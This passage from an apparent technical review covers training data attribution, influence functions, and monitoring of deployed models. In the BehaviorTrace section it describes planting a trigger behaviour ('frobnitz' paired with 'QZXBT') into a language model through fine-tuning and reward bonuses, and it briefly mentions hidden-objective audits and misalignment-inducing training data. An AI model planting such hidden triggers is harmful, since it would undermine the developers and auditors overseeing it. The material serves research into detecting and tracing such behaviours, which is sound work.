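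A lender that refuses every trader has no overlap, so it would have to approve some at random to create it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that without such approvals, a lender can keep its threshold too high. It proposes limiting how far below the threshold the lender goes, and how often, to control the cost. Insurers face the same problem if they investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can prevent the model from ever learning the true pattern, and considers adding some randomness to the selection of claims.

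Random approvals don't help if applicants react to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues note that some applicants may change their details to win approval without becoming more likely to repay. Brokers might also stop sending traders to a lender that refuses those traders. Rege proves that the rerun effect can't be identified from logs if the model has an unknown influence on who applies or what outcomes follow.

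The alternative is to rerun the process. A developer can do this if the model learns in a simulator or from text it generates itself, but the lender can't have last year's applicants apply again.

### Rollouts and the local-buffer method

In online reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards, trains on the results and then acts again with its new parameters. A rollout is the record of actions and rewards from one attempt, such as a game or a response to a prompt. Developers train many language models this way: the model writes responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Each new batch of rollouts depends on what the model has already learned, unlike preference pairs (such as those behind the flaw in OLMo 2), which exist before training starts.

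Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this dependence by studying one round at a time, when the rollouts are already in a buffer and no new data arrive. They score each record with a version of TracIn. The target quantity can be the log probability of one action, to find the records that taught the model to take it. It can also be a proxy for the total reward, the average of log π(a given s) × Â(s, a). The advantage, Â, estimates how much better action a is than the model's usual choice in situation s.

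The most harmful records in a simple grid game often had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training rewarded a bad move. Discarding harmful records before each update let the model match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six games and control tasks. When a 2.7-billion-parameter language model was trained to write less toxic text, the method cut total running time to about a quarter. The results for games and control tasks use the best of several discard rates, so they somewhat overstate how well the method would do with a rate fixed in advance.

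Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. They also cover effects only up to the end of the round, and a record's effect can change after that. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records from a simulated lunar lander that looked harmful in the short term but helped over a longer period. Their method follows a small change in the parameters through later updates and includes a separate term for the change in later rollouts.

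The method was tested by removing random sets of 4,096 records and repeating the training with fresh rollouts, 32 times for each set. On two simulated robots, the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were low, at 0.19 and 0.22, but higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. The term for later rollouts made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, so changed rollouts had little time to affect the results.

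That term seemed to help in the grid game, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. Including it raised the correlation for single records from 0.46 to 0.69. We would expect this from Rege's result on learning rates, although the 0.46 has a standard error of 0.16.

### BehaviorTrace: a planted behaviour

A filter can improve training without identifying which rollouts taught the model a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can identify those rollouts. Its sole author, who also wrote *Traceprop*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting set of tests, BehaviorTrace, is public.

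The model first trained on ten examples that paired the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the reply "QZXBT". It then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (here four) and compares their rewards. During the first 200 steps, half the responses, chosen at random, received a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus.

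In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the boosted responses and retraining reduced the frequency of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect. This is good evidence that the boosted responses reinforced the behaviour, although the earlier version gave the bonus throughout training.

The main experiment also had three runs, which differed only in random seed. The methods ranked all the training responses, and Nautiyal took as many from the top as there were boosted responses. The table shows the share of these top-ranked responses that had been boosted. "Gradient size" ranks responses only by the length of their gradient and uses no information about the behaviour.

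| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best method that targets the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. GRPO scores each response by how far its reward is from the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If all four responses to a prompt earn the same reward, they produce no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with boosted responses tended to have large gradients, whatever the model was learning from them.

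The methods had therefore found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the responses that taught it the behaviour. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. They could hardly have done better, because this test stored only one gradient per step, which gave every response in a step the same score.

### Single responses and single tokens

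Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held only hashes (short codes computed from the text), so he generated new responses from a copy of the model saved at step 100. This part of the study therefore tests whether a method can recognize responses that contain the behaviour, not whether it can find the responses that caused it.

By that step, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. The average log probability of a response's tokens, a simple measure of fluency, identified the behaviour at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same responses. The next table gives the AUROC of two rankings after a correction for fluency (guessing gives 0.5).

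| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (similarity to the behaviour) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Each ranking beat chance on two seeds, but the pair of seeds differed between rankings. When Nautiyal generated a second set of responses from the same saved model for seed 1, the score for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with guessing. The original 95% interval ran from 0.548 to 0.700, so an analyst with only the first set would have reported a real effect. The interval was misleading because it covered variation among the responses in one set but not variation between sets or between training runs.

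The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens gave one signal that appeared on all three seeds. Its cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from real responses that contained those tokens, compared with −0.11 to 0.00 for a target built by putting "QZXBT" at the start of a reply. The signal may disappear in whole responses because the trigger makes up only a few of their tokens. This is a reason to try scoring tokens separately, but it doesn't yet show that the behaviour can be traced to particular rollouts.

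The study covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted token, which a text search would find at once. The problem with gradient size depends on how GRPO scales rewards, so it may not arise with other algorithms. A habit such as flattery has no single token to trace, and Nautiyal leaves open whether the token-level signal would still be useful for such a habit. Still, the negative results are a serious warning, because a concentrated cause and an obvious behaviour should have made attribution easier.

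### Controls for attribution to rollouts

Nautiyal turns these failures into a checklist. Together with the distinction between replaying and rerunning, it suggests the following controls for anyone attributing a behaviour to rollouts:

- **Counterfactual:** State whether the attribution replays recorded data or estimates a rerun, and how many rounds it covers.
- **Simple rankings:** Compare the method with rankings by gradient size and by fluency, neither of which uses the target behaviour.
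- **Room for improvement:** Calculate the best possible score before choosing a pass mark. Among the early steps for seed 0, a perfect ranking of steps would have scored 0.58, compared with 0.47 by chance.
- **Coverage:** Check that the stored gradients include the relevant parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536, which covered about 43 tokens and missed the trigger.
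- **Target:** Build the target from responses that the model really gave.
- **Repetition:** Use several training runs and several sets of generated responses.
- **Removal:** Take out the rollouts that the method names, repeat the training with fresh rollouts, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

Most of these controls depend on what the developer saved during training. The records should include the full text of each rollout, the probability the model gave it, its reward, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A lender needs similar records of its decisions, including the probability of approval for each applicant it refused.

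## How accurate are the attributions?

An influence score predicts what would happen if someone retrained the model on different data, so researchers check it mainly by retraining. The checks differ in how much data they remove and how they measure success, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Leave-one-out correlation

The most direct way to check the attributions is to remove one training example at a time, retrain the model and compare the actual change in the target quantity with the predicted change. Researchers usually summarize the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of examples are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because it ignores the size of the predicted changes, it is enough for an operator choosing which records to inspect first, but not for one deciding whether deleting them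 would repair the model.

Checking an attribution by retraining without the record can take many runs because training is random. Suppose removing a record lowers the live loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.05. The analyst would need 200 runs with the record and 200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If removing a batch of records lowers the loss by 0.1, two runs with the batch and two without it are enough.

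### The linear datamodeling score

Many researchers therefore remove a large number of examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a common measure of this kind, has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data.
2. Train the model on each subset, usually several times, and record the average target quantity, F₁ to F_M.
3. Predict the same quantities, G₁ to G_M, by adding the influence scores of the missing examples to the original model's value.
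4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the results.

If no values are tied, this correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [M(M² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between subset i's rank among the predictions and its rank among the results.

For example, the model that predicts one constant has training outcomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, so it predicts their mean, 3. The live case has outcome 2, which gives a loss of 0.5. Removing an outcome y changes this loss by (3 − y)/6, according to the influence formula. Suppose the analyst draws five subsets, each leaving out two outcomes.

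| Outcomes removed | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 8 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 8 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.33 | 2.53 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the LDS is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The formula goes wrong because removing 4 and 8 moves the model's prediction from 3 to 1.5, past the correct answer. Three of the predicted losses are negative, which is impossible, but this does not lower the LDS because it uses only the ranks.

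Five subsets are too few for a real test, since a random ranking would score 0.6 or more about one time in six. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) used 20 subsets, each missing 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each. The earlier TRAK paper used 100 subsets, each missing half the data.

The LDS can also miss a concentrated cause. A random subset that leaves out 10% of the hospital's archive leaves out only about 20 of the 200 mislabeled hospice records. The score therefore measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing mixed groups of records, but not the effect of removing all 200 mislabeled records together.

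### Planted causes and retraining tests

Planting data with a known effect, as in the tests on corrupted data, provides a right answer to check attributions against, but planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones. A method can also succeed for the wrong reason. In BehaviorTrace, gradient size did about as well as methods that targeted the planted behaviour.

A retraining test gave the best evidence about the flaw in OLMo 2, and it is close to what an operator would do. However, it tests only the highest-ranked examples. If deleting 3,000 examples fixes a fault, only 300 of them may have been responsible. Deletion can also fail to fix the fault even if the method identified real causes, because the method may have missed other examples with the same effect.

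### The dispute over influence functions

In 2017, Koh and Liang found that influence functions worked on an image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether influence functions also work on other deep networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. To measure the actual effect of removing a training example, they removed it and trained the model for another 7,500 steps from its existing parameters. They compared the actual and predicted effects of each removal on the test flower with the highest loss, using only the most influential sixth of the training examples.

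The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it considerably. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a small difference on the Iris dataset, so most of the error came from the influence formula's straight-line extrapolation.

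Influence estimates were still good for the top-ranked examples in a six-layer network trained with weight decay on a tenth of the MNIST digits. In deeper networks, the estimates were often wrong, and their accuracy varied greatly from one test case to another. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that even leave-one-out retraining could be too noisy to be reliable.

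Bae and colleagues' reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), defines exactly what the formula estimates instead of the effect of retraining. Let θ̂ be the model's present parameters, whether or not training has finished. The formula approximates the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ bᵢ(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖².

Here bᵢ(θ) measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from its present value. For half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The middle term reweights example z as before. The last term, weighted by the damping constant λ, keeps the parameters close to their present values. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response. Damping therefore also affects which question the analyst is asking, because a larger λ lets the model change less.

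The constant model illustrates the difference. Suppose its training outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and training starts at 0 and stops at 1.5, three-quarters of the way to the minimum at 2. Retraining without the 5 for the same number of steps would end at 0.75, three-quarters of the way to the new minimum at 1. Minimizing the objective above, with λ = 0, gives 0.33 instead. If training had reached the minimum, both calculations would give 1.

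An operator who plans to retrain from scratch needs the first answer, while the second is more relevant to someone who wants to adjust the deployed model without changing its other predictions.

In 2023, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear, and re-examined the procedures for validating influence functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, published the same year, instead adopted Bae and colleagues' interpretation and applied the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Leave-one-out retraining takes far too much computation at that size, so later tests have used smaller language models.

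Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave a different defence in 2025, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They trained 500 small networks, each with a different random seed, to predict the strength of concrete. They then retrained all 500 four times, each time leaving out a different training example. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in single runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over several hundred seeds.

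A correlation based on four examples is weak evidence of how well a method ranks thousands of examples. The predictions also came from differentiating through the whole training run, which takes more computation than an influence function. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the two methods converge as training continues, apart from directions in which the loss is flat. On a smaller network, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

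Noise also can't explain all the earlier failures. In the Iris experiments, Basu and colleagues used all the data at every step and retrained from the existing parameters, which removed the usual sources of randomness. The correlation still fell to 0.51 without weight decay.

Researchers in 2026 still use different standards of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped version as exact for Bae and colleagues' quantity, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its group estimates against that quantity instead of against retraining. A good result by that standard does not establish that deleting the records identified as influential and retraining would help.

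### Attribution to a spread of outcomes

Two training runs on the same data can produce different rankings of the training examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and estimates how removing an example would change that distribution.

Suppose every model trained with a record predicts a 20% risk for a patient. Without the record, half the models predict 10% and half predict 30%. The average is 20% either way, so the record's mean influence is zero, but the record makes the models much more consistent. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far predictions would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 10 percentage points.

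The rankings depended on the choice of measure. The researchers ranked random subsets of the concrete data by their effect on the mean, the variance and the Wasserstein distance. The top 10% by mean and the top 10% by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47%. The overlap between mean and variance was 8%, about what chance would produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend a version of the LDS based on the Wasserstein distance. Of the methods they tested, only differentiation through the whole run predicted changes in variance well.

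They also tested whether averaging scores across models helps to choose data for deletion. They trained ten image classifiers on 50,000 photographs and used influence functions to select 5,000 harmful ones, either with a separate list for each model or with a single list based on the ten models' average scores. Both methods improved test accuracy, but the shared list improved it more on average.

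Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict an average over training runs better than they predict one particular run. Another possible explanation is that averaging ten sets of scores reduces the error in each. Either way, an operator who plans to retrain would do better to average scores over several models than to rely on the failing model's scores alone.

The number of runs needed for a stable ranking depends on the size of the effects. The concrete experiment needed hundreds of runs for single examples, while ten runs helped in the photograph experiment when the aim was to choose a large group. Neither experiment establishes a minimum for other models.

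### Errors in tracing a training run

Methods that follow the training run avoid the assumption that training has finished, but they have errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide these into three kinds:

- **Configuration errors** occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. The most important is a mismatch in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.
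- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations, mainly treating the effect of a removal on later updates as a straight line.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from small differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. They affect actual retraining too.

TracIn and the other existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The usual optimizer for modern models is AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over part of earlier updates. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared it and the SGD formula with actual reruns of training. Each rerun left one example out of one training step and kept the rest of the data the same. The table shows the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

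| Model and data | SGD formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | SGD formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the optimizer improved the correlation in every case. The largest relative gain was for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, where the correlation rose sixfold, but only to 0.09. The corrected correlation is therefore a better guide for an operator than the percentage improvement.

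For the simple network, the researchers also measured how much each kind of error contributed. Once they had corrected the optimizer, the straight-line approximation caused the vast majority of the remaining error, and system errors were small. Algorithm errors grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. For examples used near the end of training, the rankings within each step were almost perfect at every learning rate. This is encouraging for a short update, because algorithm errors have little time to build up.

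The researchers also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the digit networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameters. An analyst could use them to flag unreliable scores, although an error in the parameters may have little effect on the live loss.

These experiments cover models with up to about a billion parameters and skip an example in only one training step. Deleting a record from the archive is a larger change because it removes the record from every step that would have used it, so the correlations may not hold for deletion.

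### When parameters outnumber training examples

A model can also have so many parameters that a single training example largely determines some of them. Removing that example changes the Hessian substantially, but the influence formula keeps the Hessian fixed, so it underestimates the effect. For linear and logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose dividing each example's influence on the parameters by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage.

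In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01 and the correction is about 1%. With 5,000 parameters, the average is 0.5 and the correction doubles a typical score. If parameters outnumber examples, the model needs a penalty on large parameters to have a unique solution, and a strong penalty shrinks the correction.

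Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression models for images, sound and email. One model distinguished dogs from fish using 2,048 features but only 1,800 training examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and retrained the models. The rescaled scores were close to the actual effects in nearly every case, while the ordinary scores were usually too small. The rescaled score also gave a much better estimate of the effect of adding a mislabeled photograph of a car to another classifier's training data.

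The correction helps explain why Koh and colleagues found that influence functions underestimated group effects but ranked the groups well. The ordinary scores are too small, but they are in the right order if every example needs about the same correction. If the corrections differ, the order can be wrong too. This happened with a classifier of cats and dogs, where ordinary influence functions ranked the removed groups incorrectly but the rescaled version remained accurate.

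Rescaling does not solve the problem of duplicated errors. Each of the ten copies of the faulty rare-disease record has a leverage of 1/11, so the correction raises the predicted total from 8.3 to 9.1 percentage points, while the actual effect is 90.9. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions in the parameters, but identical copies all affect the same direction. The method also requires a Hessian inverse, and Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression.

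### Redundancy and distractors in language models

The text used to train language models often repeats the same fact across many documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests how this repetition affects attribution by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. Some documents teach that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and others teach arbitrary rules for sorting objects. Because these facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data, the researchers know which documents taught each one.

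The experiments varied the number of documents per fact and, for the functions, added distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about an irrelevant function. If N documents taught a fact, a method's score was the share of those documents it placed in its top N. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the score of EK-FAC influence functions fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. For the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

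A low score here may be consistent with accurate estimates of leave-one-out influence, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact may have no effect. But a user who wants to know where the model learned the fact would get the wrong documents.

The researchers trace much of the failure to the loss function, whose near-zero gradients also hide memorized records. When the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)), so at p = 0.99 it is one hundredth as large. In one test with distractors, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss alone raised this to 35%, using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

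They then ran a retraining test on a separate set of real facts, with eight random seeds. The test aimed to find documents whose removal would make the model forget the facts, so a larger drop in accuracy is better. For TRAK, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference in this test, so the perfect score on invented facts overstates how much that step helps elsewhere.

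Simple word matching did well throughout the invented-fact tests because the function names and rule words were distinctive. The tests cover only single-token answers, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on habits such as flattery.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

None of the accuracy tests described here compares predicted and actual effects on live cases after a population or its outcomes have changed. The closest is the test with invented facts, where the questions used wording that the researchers had kept out of the training documents. A change in wording is much milder than the arrival of a new kind of patient.

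Basu and colleagues found that attribution accuracy depends heavily on the test case, so a score measured on familiar cases may not apply to the live window. Accuracy also varies in the constant model, where the same training data and five subsets give an LDS of 0.6 for a live case with outcome 2 and 1 for one with outcome 0.

Adding up the effects of individual data points is also least reliable for types of cases that are rare in the training data, so the errors may be largest on the cases that a distribution shift introduces.

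Operators who know the outcomes in the live window can measure attribution accuracy on it directly. A lender whose model trains in three seconds could train 50 models on each of 20 random subsets in 50 minutes, then calculate the LDS with average live loss as the target. For a language model, a more realistic option is a retraining test on the latest update, with recent prompts as the live cases.

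## What should operators be shown?

The methods described so far mostly identify live cases or training examples, but the monitoring tools that operators can buy or download mainly report on features, the columns of the input data.

### What monitoring tools report

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers SageMaker Model Monitor, which tracks data quality, model quality, bias drift and feature attribution drift (a change in how much the model relies on each feature), according to AWS's *Model Monitor FAQs*. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes a replacement built partly on Evidently AI, an open-source library that compares a current dataset with a reference one.

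Evidently AI makes this comparison separately for each feature, prediction or outcome column and returns "drift detected" or "not detected". AWS's main tool for batches of predictions alerts the operator by default when more than 30% of features have drifted. Once outcomes arrive, the AWS tools calculate accuracy and similar measures, and can do so for subgroups the operator chooses, such as age bands or regions. DataRobot, a commercial platform, plots how far each feature has drifted against its importance to the model.

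None of this documentation describes a way to trace a drop in performance to training examples. The AWS tools store individual predictions, so the staff could look up the failing cases, but they would have to work out themselves which cases explain the drop.

The default alarms could also miss the hospital's problem. Suppose its model uses 20 features, and the new clinic reports one blood test in the wrong unit. One drifted feature in 20 is 5%, below the 30% threshold. A lighter AWS version alerts when the share exceeds 5%, so it would not send an alert either unless the staff had marked that blood test as critical. The default accuracy alarm would not go off because its threshold is 80%, and the hospital's accuracy fell only from 90% to 84%. Alarms for other measures might still go off, and AWS expects operators to adjust the thresholds. Calculating a separate error rate for each referring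 clinic would have revealed the problem, but someone would first have to think to do this.

### When explanations stay the same

A model's performance can fall without a change in which features it relies on most, so a ranking of features may not alert operators to the failure. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) created drift, mostly by adding noise to the inputs, and measured feature importance. Its method, TreeSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide a tree-based model's prediction among its features. On synthetic data, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its five most important features stayed the same, in the same order.

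They also added noise to the age and race columns of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The model's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend that it wrongly predicted would, rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, although accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the change.

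The explanations did change in some tests. On data about crime in different communities, stronger noise lowered a model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81 and changed two of TreeSHAP's top three features. An unchanged list of important features is therefore weak evidence that a model still works. Group error rates are a more direct check once outcomes are available.

Explanations can also become less faithful to the model they describe. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied a fraud detector that scores how unusual each payment is. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with their typical values and measured how much the score changed. This change shrank by 9% between the first and last of four later periods. In retrained models, replacing the top five features from the old model's explanations changed the score only 72% to 77% as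 much as replacing the top five from the new models' own explanations. The study covers only one dataset and one kind of detector, but it gives a good reason to state which model version an explanation came from and to generate new explanations after an update.

### Alarm fatigue

Zafar and colleagues combined several signals and raised an alert if any one of them changed. This produced an alert in all 22 tests, including one in which the model's AUROC did not change. They acknowledge the risk of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms require no action. Every test contained drift, so the results do not show how often the alarm would go off without drift.

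This could easily happen in practice. In Ozechi's data, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features drifted in each period, but a separate classifier, trained on earlier labeled payments, did not get significantly worse. A rule that alerts when 30% of features drift would have gone off in every period. Part of the reason is the amount of data, about 59,000 payments in each period and about 354,000 in the training data. With samples that large, the test Ozechi used can flag a feature at the 5% level if the share of payments below some value differs by as little as 0.6 percentage points between the two.

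Suppose an alarm goes off in 22 weeks of the year, but the model has got worse in only two of them. Staff who investigate every alarm will find nothing 20 times, and may well ignore the next one. It would be better to alert them only when the whole confidence interval for the rise in loss lies above a tolerance set in advance. The feature results can stay hidden until someone needs them for a diagnosis. If outcomes arrive late, a drift alert could instead prompt an expert to label a small random sample, which takes less work than a full investigation.

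### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' remarks with a review of 87 papers. The remarks come from notes sorted by theme, so they show which problems practitioners face but not how common each is. The report also concentrates on generative AI.

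Participants asked how to detect when a model has become stale, and how frequent fixes affect the monitoring of drift. Every fix can reset the baseline and so hide a gradual decline. If a model loses half a point of accuracy a month and the team always compares it with the month before, no single comparison may look alarming, but the model will be six points worse after a year. Participants also wanted clear baselines, and thresholds for how far performance may fall before someone reviews the model.

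Participants said they lacked reliable true outcomes to compare predictions with. User complaints are a poor substitute. Participants expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or to respond only when they were unhappy. A report based on complaints would then overstate the error rate and include little information about people who had no reason to suspect an error.

Logs are often fragmented because different parts of a system run on different machines. At the hospital, the input might be in the laboratory's system, the prediction on a server and the outcome in the patient's file. If the staff could match these records for only half of the clinic's 300 patients, they might see only 45 of the clinic's 90 errors. The overall error rate would then appear to be 115 out of 850, or 13.5%, instead of 16%. The AWS tools address this by giving each prediction an ID and matching it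 with the outcome later. A report should state how many cases could not be matched.

### Who can act on what

One participant asked NIST, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The answer depends on who holds the data. When a hospital buys a model, the hospital is the deployer and the company that built it is the provider.

| | Usually has access to | Can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Live cases, outcomes, local systems | Repair inputs, have staff check predictions, stop using the model for some cases |
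| Provider | Training data, model parameters, training logs | Correct or add training examples, retrain, offer an earlier version |

Rao and colleagues report that participants called this problem "information asymmetry". A provider may not know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor it and share what they find. Personal data in the logs, or the provider's own privacy commitments, may prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The team without access to the training data failed.

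The hospital can show that the new clinic accounts for the drop, but only the provider can search its archive for the faulty hospice records, and to do so it needs to know which patients the model fails on. The hospital could send those cases with identifying details removed. If it has the model's parameters, it could instead send the gradient of the loss averaged over the clinic's patients, which is the only quantity from the live window used in the influence formula. The average gradient can still reveal something about the patients, and the provider could not use it to check whether their outcomes were recorded correctly.

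If the provider will not help, the hospital can still protect patients by having doctors check the model's predictions for the clinic or by stopping its use there.

### Privacy of the records shown

A named example is useful because someone can look at it, but doing so may expose a patient. Rao and colleagues cite work describing this conflict as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They also cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify someone even if the identifier reveals nothing. For example, "Woman of 94, admitted from the new clinic on 3 March" might identify a patient to anyone who works there.

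A widely read report should therefore give case numbers and broad descriptions, and leave the full files in a system that only authorized staff can open. Developers may need access to those files, since privacy controls slowed Anthropic's engineers as they looked for the faults in Claude. Training records need the same care, because they may concern patients of other hospitals. The provider could tell the hospital that 200 hospice records had wrong outcomes without showing it the records.

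Group totals can also reveal individual outcomes. Suppose one report lists 12 patients and 5 errors for a subgroup, and the next lists 13 patients and 6 errors. Anyone who knows which patient joined the group can infer that the model was wrong about that person, and may work out what happened to them. A minimum subgroup size helps, but the same comparison works for large groups, so the operator should also avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by only one or two people.

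### What users asked for

Researchers have rarely asked practitioners what they want from training data attribution. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed six model developers and four end-users, most of them in fields such as healthcare and human resources. None of them used training data attribution or knew much about it. The developers often traced faults to data, including wrong labels, missing values and dates that software had read as whole numbers. One thought a single training example would be uninformative in a large dataset and wanted to know about whole collections. A doctor had little time for explanations and called going back and forth with a system "absolutely unrealistic".

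Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) followed this with a survey of 31 developers in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The developers wanted reliable, stable attributions that let them follow their own hunches when debugging. They generally preferred attributions that pointed to groups of examples rather than single ones. For the hospital, this suggests that a developer would rather read "200 hospice patients entered as recovered" than a ranked list of 200 record numbers.

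Both studies examined what people needed but did not test whether attributions improved their decisions. More recent work has not filled this gap. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for large models, tests how useful the retrieved training examples would be for human inspection. But the examples were rated by a language model rather than a person, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have systematic preferences.

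Accurate attributions may also be hard to interpret. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores could identify training examples that made language models more or less misaligned, but it offers no convincing explanation of what set those examples apart. The most influential examples also differed between models. Choosing examples by how wrong and assertive they were worked less well than choosing them by influence. A developer who reads a few of these examples may still think of a plausible explanation and remove the wrong data because of it.

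An experiment could test whether attributions help. One group of developers would see the training examples a method ranked highest, and another would see randomly chosen examples from the same archive. Each group would propose a change to the data, and the researchers would retrain the model with each change and compare the live loss. The random examples control for the possibility that reading any examples helps developers spot errors.

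### A sample report

The one-page report below is an example for the fictional hospital used throughout, and all its results are invented. In this example, the hospital trained its own model, so it has both the live cases and the archive.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size of the drop | The error rate rose from 10% to 16%, with 1,000 cases in each window. The 95% interval for the rise is 3.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Another 20 live cases have no outcome yet. |
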